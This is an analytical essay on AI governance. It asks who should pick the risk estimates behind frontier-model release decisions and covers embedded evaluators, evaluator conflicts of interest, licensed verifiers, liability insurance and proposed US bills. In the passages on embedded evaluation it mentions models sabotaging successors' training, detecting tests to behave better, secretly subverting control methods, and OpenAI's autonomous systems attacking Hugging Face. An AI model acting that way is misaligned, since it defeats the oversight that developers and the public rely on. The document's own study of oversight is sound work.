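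Defenders can correctly reply that in this example a company that paused alone would give up its business and leave the danger unchanged. That is a strong reason not to hold one company to a limit that its rivals ignore, but it doesn't show that the company should choose the estimates. An outside body with access to all three developers could estimate marginal risk better than any of them. When Anthropic relies on this argument, its policy does at least require the Risk Report to explain what the company knows about competitors, how the comparison affected its assessment and what it did to encourage regulation.

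### Reputation, lawsuits and staff

A company that understated a danger could lose customers, employees and court cases if people found out, but a year without an accident would not expose the mistake. Concern for reputation is better at deterring failures that outsiders can see, such as skipping a promised test.

Employees can see more, and they could refuse to work on a release, resign or speak publicly. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and updates the board on the reports every quarter. It also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. The reporting system is weakest when the estimate itself is in dispute, because nobody has necessarily breached the policy if the chief executive accepts an estimate that an employee thinks is far too low.

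Staff pressure can also work against oversight. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. He returned four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts. The episode showed that employees can overturn a board's decision, and employees who own shares have a financial reason to side with management. It is not evidence of how staff would respond to a dangerous model, because an independent review found that the board had acted over a breakdown in trust, not AI safety.

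### Who can say no inside the company

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust because the company's legal duty to weigh the public interest does not make its directors accountable to the public. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The founders helped select the first group. Frazier calls this reliance on five people a gamble on their character.

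In late October 2026, the Trust had one empty seat and four members: Neil Shah, a global health expert; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without AI safety expertise have to rely more on the company's briefings when they judge whether a risk estimate is too low.

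The Trust's main power is to elect and remove four of the seven directors. It has no vote on most other shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's stock market filing, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes that elect the other three directors. If the Trust objected to a release that did not rely on a marginal-risk argument, its strongest option would be to replace directors and hope the new ones intervened in time.

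Even the Trust's majority on the board is conditional. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing TechCrunch, reports in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) that the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice for one designated seat of its four and send the decision to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). If employees filled that seat, the Trust and the founders would each have chosen three directors, and employees, most of whom own shares, would have chosen the seventh.

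The Trust has appointed directors, but public accounts of its work do not mention it removing one or stopping a release. That could mean the company has given it no cause, that it has influenced decisions privately or that it is reluctant to act. It has been slow to use even its power to appoint directors. One of its board seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in late October, which left its appointees with three of the six filled seats. Under the charter in force before the stock market listing, the chief executive could usually break a tie (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). Outsiders also had little basis for judging how free the trustees were to act, because the agreement that governs the Trust was still secret in October (Bilanz, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, 2026).

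OpenAI has a more direct check. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the safety committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The Foundation can also appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. But it owns 26% of that company, and many of its directors also sit on the company's board. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board, which reduces that conflict. But even a determined committee has to start from the evidence the company gives it.

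### What developers would have to show

Letting developers choose the risk estimates is defensible if their internal estimates do not tend to understate risk, or if outside estimates would be worse. The second condition depends partly on the first, because a developer's better knowledge can make up for a small bias but not a large one.

Suppose outside estimates centre on the true risk but have a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The developer's estimates are more precise, with a standard deviation of a factor of three, but may be biased downwards. The limit is again 0.1%. The table shows how often relying on each would lead to the wrong decision about a dangerous model (true risk 0.5%) and a safe one (true risk 0.02%).

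| Source of the estimate | Passes the dangerous model | Blocks the safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider, no lean | 24% | 24% |
| Developer, no lean | 7% | 7% |
| Developer, estimates half the true risk | 20% | 2% |
| Developer, estimates a tenth of the true risk | 74% | Under 0.1% |

With these invented numbers, the developer is safer than the outsider until it underestimates the true risk by a factor of about 2.3. Beyond that, it passes the dangerous model more often than the outsider does, although it still blocks fewer safe ones. The case for developer choice therefore depends on how much the developer underestimates risk, which cannot be inferred from its good intentions or better access.

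Developers could measure part of the bias in their risk estimates by recording predictions about near-term events, such as when a model will cross a capability threshold or how long a safeguard will withstand attack, and checking them against what happens. They cannot do this for catastrophes that have not happened. Honest errors should overstate the danger about as often as they understate it, so at least 16 of 20 independent predictions would understate it by chance only about 0.6% of the time. A good score would not prove that estimates of rarer disasters were sound, but it would be better evidence than the companies' assurances. Developers would have to publish all the predictions, including the embarrassing ones, or the record would have the same selection problem as the estimates.

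## The case for developer-chosen estimates under outside review

A developer could keep the final say over a release and choose which risk estimate to act on, while credible outsiders saw the same evidence and published their own judgment. The developer could still pick the convenient estimate, but customers, investors, lawmakers and its own staff would see if the outsiders disagreed.

METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models for dangerous behaviour, support this kind of review, as does the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve evaluation groups. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes putting evaluators inside companies as a good first step, and the Forum wants it to complement other kinds of oversight. Someone can therefore support outside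 review now and still want an independent body to take over later.

### What a second opinion adds

The hypothetical model described earlier has a true risk of 0.5%, five times the limit, but it passes 75% of the time if the developer uses the lowest of five honest estimates. Suppose three reviewers who were not chosen for their views also publish estimates, and these vary as widely as the developer's. In 85% of cases, at least two of the three will put the risk above the limit, so the public will usually get a warning.

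Readers need to see all three estimates, though. If the true risk is 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, there is a better than even chance that at least one reviewer will put it above the limit, but only a 15% chance that two or more will. A single estimate above the limit is therefore weak evidence of danger. These figures assume that the reviewers don't share mistakes, which they might if they all work from the developer's data.

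The warning becomes less reliable if the developer picks lenient reviewers. If the three reviewers' estimates centred on a third of the true risk, a majority would warn about the dangerous model only 63% of the time. So the case for outside review depends heavily on who the reviewers are, even if they are all honest.

A warning also has to have consequences for the developer, and there is some sign that it can. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work led some people to call for new regulation. But political pressure is slow, and a company that expects a large profit from a release may put up with it. Apollo Research concedes that outside evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

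### How much outsiders can verify

Reviewers can judge only the evidence they know about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much readers can rely on an audit. Brundage used to work at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes such audits.

At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. They see some non-public information but take much of what the company tells them on trust. At each higher level, they see more and rely less on the company's word. At AAL-4, they check the company continuously, with methods that should work even if it is trying to deceive them.

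According to the security blog RockCyber, the paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Even the best current assessments lack the access to non-public information that auditors in established industries routinely have.

For now, outside review is much better at catching a company that interprets its evidence too favourably than one that hides the worst of it. This is still useful, because a conflict of interest mostly works by leading people who believe they are being fair to interpret evidence favourably. But anyone relying on a review also has to trust the developer not to withhold evidence.

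### From testing finished models to working inside the company

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of skills such as hacking and deceiving overseers. But outside testers typically received a nearly finished model shortly before release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late. A model can cause harm during internal use, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures that testing the model alone cannot check, such as whether monitoring covers every copy of it. Finally, models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better.

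The alternative is an *embedded evaluator*, an external reviewer whose staff work inside the developer and have access to its internal systems, documents or employees. The idea gained support after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

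In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also called for outside organisations to be embedded.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

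This was far more than outsiders could learn by testing a finished model. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

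### The open letter of September 18

Six days after Altman's pledge, more than a hundred researchers and leaders of organisations published terms for making such arrangements credible. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. AI companies should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
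- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the board without a filter, and companies should redact only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, within a time limit.
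- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should be secure enough to survive them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

These conditions would limit a developer's influence over nearly all of the five choices. The developer would find it harder to pick lenient reviewers if it had to choose several with different views. Employee-level access would let the reviewers look for evidence the developer did not think to offer or chose to withhold. But the developer would still choose the reviewers and decide what to do with their advice.

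Some signatories have an interest in the outcome because they run or work for organisations that companies might embed, and stricter conditions would give those organisations more access and influence. That doesn't make the conditions wrong, and most of them would also make it harder to bias the evaluators' work in a company's favour.

OpenAI published its own terms four days after the letter. The terms list four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for how assessors should work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The principles include allowing time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is common practice for security flaws, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. It makes less sense for a disagreement about the size of a risk, where there may be nothing to fix and a delay could keep the disagreement from the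 public until after a release.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreements differ a good deal in what the assessors may examine and publish.

Apollo Research has made the largest stated commitment. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for subversion, meaning a model secretly undermining the methods that keep it or its successors under control. They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitoring a model's reasoning would reveal it. In the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data, test results,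 monitoring records and conversations with some researchers.

Apollo Research will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation requirement prevents an offhand remark from becoming a published finding, but it gives OpenAI control over some of the evidence that employees are best placed to provide.

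METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can sample versions of the model from different points in the run, read records of what the model did, and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

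Transluce's pilot is shorter, running for six weeks from early December, and covers OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating to earn rewards during training. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work on site with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, many past transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs.

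Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does little to give the public a second opinion on OpenAI's risk estimates.

### How far the pilots fall short of employee-level access

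The terms that Transluce published can be set against the Forum's letter.

| Subject | The Forum's letter | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff doing comparable work | Selected models, tests and documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | None, apart from computing and workspace |
| Redactions | Only to protect critical interests, within a time limit | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
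| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Unredacted findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which Transluce can also contact directly if other routes fail |
| Publication | Findings and evidence | Findings about released models only |

Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. It promises to report what further access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse requests, if readers care about refusals.

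The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for release decisions, because these are the models the company has yet to decide whether to release. If Transluce found something alarming in one, the safety committee would learn of it and could halt the release. The public would have to wait to find out, and might never learn that there had been a disagreement.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. In Apollo Research's pilot, evaluators who are approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who believes management is ignoring a danger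 is unlikely to speak up under that rule.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

That defence is plausible for a narrow claim. An evaluator checking whether one monitoring system works may need its code and records more than everyone's messages. The defence is weaker for a broad claim, such as that no model has attempted subversion during internal use, because evidence against it could be anywhere in the company. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo Research's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in early December that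 OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale said the limits might prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definite conclusion.

Mowshowitz notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, and he considers the chosen groups credible. He adds that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger promise. Outside review helped here because the evaluators could publish their terms, which let others see within days that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. But OpenAI still decided how much access to give.

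### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

Good access helps little if the evaluator has reasons to please the developer. In December 2025, the Forum published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations with a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR and Transluce were among the first to use it.

AEF-1's firmest rule on independence is that the developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The Forum's letter, which recommends AEF-1 as a model, also rules out any reward that depends on the findings. An ordinary fee would satisfy that condition, even if the evaluator hoped that a friendly report would lead to more paid work.

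AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose most other ties, such as a stake that one of the developer's competitors holds in the evaluator. The checklist also includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. A general clause requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly, which could cover ties that the specific questions miss.

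The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published two critiques of these arrangements. The first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traced where the Forum's members get their money and staff. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and concluded in a second post that it had large gaps.

### Past jobs, future jobs and families

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) first objects that the employment question covers only the present. Someone who left the developer last month, or who is waiting for a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually also ask about recent years. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

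Bak-Coleman's most striking example comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer for simultaneous employment was still "No". His source for the talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR had told its readers about them even though the checklist question did not require it. The example therefore shows a gap in the standard more than concealment by METR. It also shows that METR considered disclosure sufficient where stricter rules might have taken the person off the project.

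He makes a related complaint about METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI among other companies. One contributor had recently moved from OpenAI to METR, but the report's AEF-1 checklist omits this. Former employees can be valuable reviewers because they know where a company's problems are likely to be, but they may also have friends or shares there, or hold a grudge. Asking reviewers about their ties over the past few years would let readers take this into account without excluding anyone from reviewing.

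Family ties raise the same issue. AEF-1 covers shares that an evaluator's spouse, partner or dependants hold directly, but it has no specific question about shares held by a brother or sister. Anthropic's policy is stricter here than the evaluators' own standard, because it bars reviewers related to anyone at the company. The Forum could close all these gaps by adding a few questions to the checklist.

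### Competitors' stakes

AEF-1's rule on control applies to the developer under review, so it would not by itself stop one AI company from controlling an evaluator that assesses a rival. Such an evaluator might exaggerate the rival's risks, and would have a reason to learn as much as it could about the rival's technology.

Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and nineteen months later OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would still allow it to work as an assessor. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

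Goodfire may have had a reason to please OpenAI too. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An offer to buy an evaluator could influence it much as a job offer to one of its staff could, but on a far larger scale.

AI evaluators could adopt a conflict-of-interest rule from medicine. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write guidelines, a panelist with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An evaluation team could likewise use the technical skills of someone in job talks with the developer but leave the conclusions to others.

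### Donors and future access

Bak-Coleman's broader objection is about who funds the reviewers. Many of the Forum's members refuse payment from the companies they review and rely on charitable donors instead. He points out that some of the billionaires behind those charities have also invested in AI companies, and that staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. AEF-1 does not require disclosure of donors' stakes. He asks how readers would feel about a similar arrangement between oil companies and the groups that monitor them.

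Bak-Coleman expects people to answer that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that many former employees have sold their shares. Those steps reduce the financial interest, but the evaluator still depends on the donor. He also quotes a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. The test is sensible, but readers can apply it only if they know what the donors own.

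These ties could push an estimate in either direction. A donor who owns shares in AI companies gains if evaluators find little danger. But many of these donors fund this work because they fear a catastrophe from AI, and an evaluator who wants another grant might find it safer to sound worried. Bak-Coleman documents the ties but does not show that they changed a finding. Under Thompson's definition, they create a conflict of interest whether or not they did.

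Reviewers' dependence on the developer for future access is the most difficult problem, because it is inherent in outside review. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January, so it may be writing its first report while OpenAI decides how much to show it next time. Even an honest reviewer in that position might give the company the benefit of the doubt on a close call.

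A developer could reduce the pressure by agreeing in advance to several years of access, with no right to cancel over an unfavourable finding. The Forum's condition on retaliation is a step towards this. But it is hard to prove that a company declined to renew an agreement because of a critical report, since it can always say it found someone better.

### Whether disclosure cures a conflict

Because AEF-1 relies heavily on disclosure, its value depends on how people behave after disclosing a conflict or learning of one. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students estimated the value of the coins in several jars and earned money for accuracy. They saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, so other students who had looked more closely advised them.

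The researchers paid some advisers for helping an estimator guess accurately, and others for getting an estimator to guess high. Only some estimators learned that their adviser benefited from high guesses. Advisers with no conflict suggested an average of $16.48, those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration, from $3.68 to $7.68.

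Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not by enough to make up for the extra $4, so they earned less than estimators who didn't know about it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, found the effect again and tested two explanations. Advisers exaggerate more because they expect the other person to discount their advice, and because they feel freer to exaggerate once that person has been warned.

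Other experiments have given different results. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters stated theirs in the title of their 2013 paper, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. More of them declined when they had to disclose conflicts, so that they would have nothing to disclose.

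Professional evaluators differ from students advising a stranger about a jar of coins. They sign their reports, other experts check their work, and they could lose their donors if they became known for leniency. So disclosure may not make them more biased. The finding that people struggle to discount conflicted advice applies more easily to their reports. A reader who learns that one member of METR's team was in job talks with Anthropic cannot work out how much to add to the risk estimate, and may reasonably add nothing.

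Together, the experiments suggest that disclosure works best for ties evaluators can avoid. If AEF-1 included a question about job talks, staff would have a reason to postpone them until after the review. A question about future access would achieve little, because every evaluator would have to give the same answer.

In the 2011 study, people also discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it next to unbiased advice. Publishing a reviewer's estimate beside the developer's could help readers in the same way. But the second adviser in that study had no stake in the participants' answers, and a developer that picks its own reviewers cannot easily show that they have no stake in the estimate.

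## The case for giving the choice to an independent body

Some critics would take the choice of estimates away from developers altogether. Their argument has four steps:

1. Whoever selects the risk estimates can often decide whether a model passes, even if every estimate is honest.
2. The developer gains from a pass.
3. Outside review can embarrass a developer that picks a convenient estimate, but the developer keeps both the choice and the gain.
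4. So someone who does not gain from a pass should select the estimates.

Anthropic accepts much of this, since its policy describes third-party oversight as probably the best long-run way to judge safety arguments. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wants that oversight sooner, and in a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), it asked for binding safety standards set by government and mandatory, independent audits. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) points out that Boeing is not the only judge of whether its planes are fit to fly, and that drug companies don't decide whether their own trial results are good enough. The article's other example, company accounts, is weaker, because a public company generally hires and pays its own auditor.

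The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the four steps, that whoever takes over can judge risk well enough. In the earlier comparison of developers and outsiders, a single unbiased outsider passed the dangerous model 24% of the time. But an independent body can ask several outsiders. If it took the geometric mean of five independent estimates, it would pass the dangerous model only 6% of the time, about as often as an unbiased developer. If mistakes common to all five accounted for half the variance in their estimates, that would rise to 18%, close to the 20% for a developer that reports half the true risk. An independent body can therefore know less than the developer and still judge risk well enough, as long as its experts don't all rely on the same information.

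### Licensed verifiers

Most current proposals rely on an *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a government-licensed private body that certifies or audits AI developers. The government decides what outcomes it wants, and the IVOs work out how to test for them and compete for developers' business. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy analyst Dean Ball. Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to account. Ball proposed "private governance", in which certification is voluntary but protects developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

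Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's version into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favours the approach because different organisations would build the models, test them and set the standards. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, a court would also assume that a certified company had met a heightened standard of care unless the person suing it could show otherwise (a "rebuttable presumption").

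States have begun to try this. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded developers from liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general, but it failed in 2026. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 creating a multiyear pilot in which the consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

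The federal FRONTIER Act would require the biggest developers to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The version they introduced covered developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, counted over three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026). The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the IVO would judge how much risk is acceptable as well as how much there is.

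The July text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), gives IVOs better terms than any embedded evaluator has obtained. A developer would have to give its IVO timely access to the staff, systems and unredacted documents it reasonably needed. The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not suppress it. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

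Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. The revised bill also leaves stronger state laws in force, whereas the July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers.

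### How the conflict comes back

According to AI Frontiers, a serious flaw in all these schemes is that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Licensing narrows the list of candidates, but the developer still picks from it.

Suppose Connecticut approves all five IVOs, all are honest, and their estimates vary as widely as those in the earlier examples. Before choosing, a developer would probably know the IVOs' reputations but not their estimates. If half the variance in the estimates came from lasting differences in outlook and half from factors specific to the model being assessed, a developer that always hired the IVO known for the lowest risk estimates would get the dangerous model through about 55% of the time, compared with 24% if the IVO were chosen at random.

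Competition could then make the IVOs more lenient, because strict ones would lose business and know that their strictness was the reason. Only a few companies are large enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, so losing one client could cost an IVO a fifth of its income or more.

A common safeguard is to ban fees that depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act's July text does this for a separate annual audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. A draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to Congress would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Like the Forum's condition on payment, these rules would still let a developer hire someone else the next year.

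Liability protection makes the conflict of interest worse. Fear of lawsuits is one of a developer's few commercial reasons for caution, and a certificate under SB 813 would have removed much of that fear. Developers would therefore have gained more from a lenient independent verification organisation (IVO) than they do from a lenient reviewer today, when a favourable review brings only good publicity.

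Defenders can answer that an IVO that went easy on a client could lose its licence, and with it all its other clients. The FAI, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that the bill draws on the expertise and capacity of private specialists while the Commerce Department sets the licensing criteria. The July version would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry.

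The threat works well against an IVO that skips tests or hides results, but poorly against one that is merely optimistic. The department would have to show that an estimate was too low, and honest experts' estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred. A simpler fix would be for the department to license IVOs and also assign them to developers, much as reformers once proposed for credit ratings.

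According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If each developer chooses its own auditor, the auditors will already depend on developers for business before Congress has voted on any of these bills.

### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance for the harm their models do to other people. The insurer would need its own estimate of the risk to set a premium. It would lose money on average if it underestimated the risk, whereas an IVO would still collect its fee.

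Suppose a policy pays up to $10 billion after a catastrophe. If the true risk is 0.5% a year, the insurer should expect claims to average $50 million a year. If it accepts a developer's estimate of 0.1% and charges $10 million a year, it will lose an average of $40 million a year. The insurer therefore has a reason to doubt what the developer says and to send in its own evaluators.

An insurer may also care about harm that no single company has a reason to prevent. An essay by LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of fire. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, so its owner has too little reason to pay for it, but an insurer that covers most of the street gets most of the benefit. Similarly, the three developers with interchangeable models in the earlier example could each report a marginal risk of zero, but a company that insured all three would have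 to pay out whichever model a terrorist used, so it would charge for the whole 0.5%.

Insurance doesn't stop developers from favoring low risk estimates, however, because they would shop for the cheapest policy. The lowest quote tends to come from the insurer that has most underestimated the risk. With a yearly risk of 0.5%, that insurer would wait 200 years for a claim on average and could look well run for decades. Insurers have seen this problem in other markets and raise their quotes to allow for it, and their regulators require them to hold capital against claims. These measures should keep the most underpriced policies off the market, but a price war over AI cover would still be harmful.

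The hardest objection is that the losses could be too large for any insurer to cover, as Anthropic's warning to investors suggests. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the policy limit is $10 billion, and a precaution would halve the 0.5% annual risk. The precaution would save society an average of $2.5 billion a year but save the insurer only $25 million. The insurer would therefore insist on the precaution if it cost $20 million a year, but would have no financial reason to if it cost $100 million. It would also have no financial reason to guard against human extinction, since no one would be left to make a claim.

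A supporter can reply that insurance need not cover the whole loss to yield a useful estimate. An insurer with $10 billion at stake needs an accurate probability even if it would pay for only 1% of the damage, and a regulator could use that probability to decide which precautions to require. The American nuclear industry already insures its plants in layers. Operators buy private insurance for the first losses and share the next layer among themselves, and the law caps their liability beyond that. This reply works for disasters somewhat larger than the policy, but it is weaker for the very worst outcomes. Most of an insurer's expected claims would come from smaller, more common losses, such as cyberattacks, so its evaluators would concentrate on those.

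Insurers also lack the claims data they normally use, because no AI catastrophe has produced any. They would have to rely on expert judgment, as the developer does. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers cannot see which models their customers use, how customers govern them or whether the safety measures customers describe exist. It notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed ways to verify customers' security well enough to reduce risk as well as price it.

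CSIS is mainly describing businesses that use AI, and an insurer would find it easier to inspect five developers than thousands of their customers. CSIS also thinks the other problems would be easier to fix once insurers could see what they were insuring. Compulsory insurance could help, since a developer that needed a policy to operate would find it hard to refuse an inspection. Without compulsion, progress depends on customers and financiers. Miles Brundage, who promotes frontier AI audits, told Fortune (2026) in January that large businesses buying AI might demand audits of the models. But a business mostly wants to know whether a model will work for it and expose it to hidden risks, which is a narrower question than whether the model could kill people outside the business.

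### A government evaluator that can block a release

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception," Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Under the discussion draft that followed in December, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone inside or outside the company used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

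The draft would therefore cover models that a company keeps for internal use, which OpenAI's current assessors are not allowed to publish about. It would also let CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

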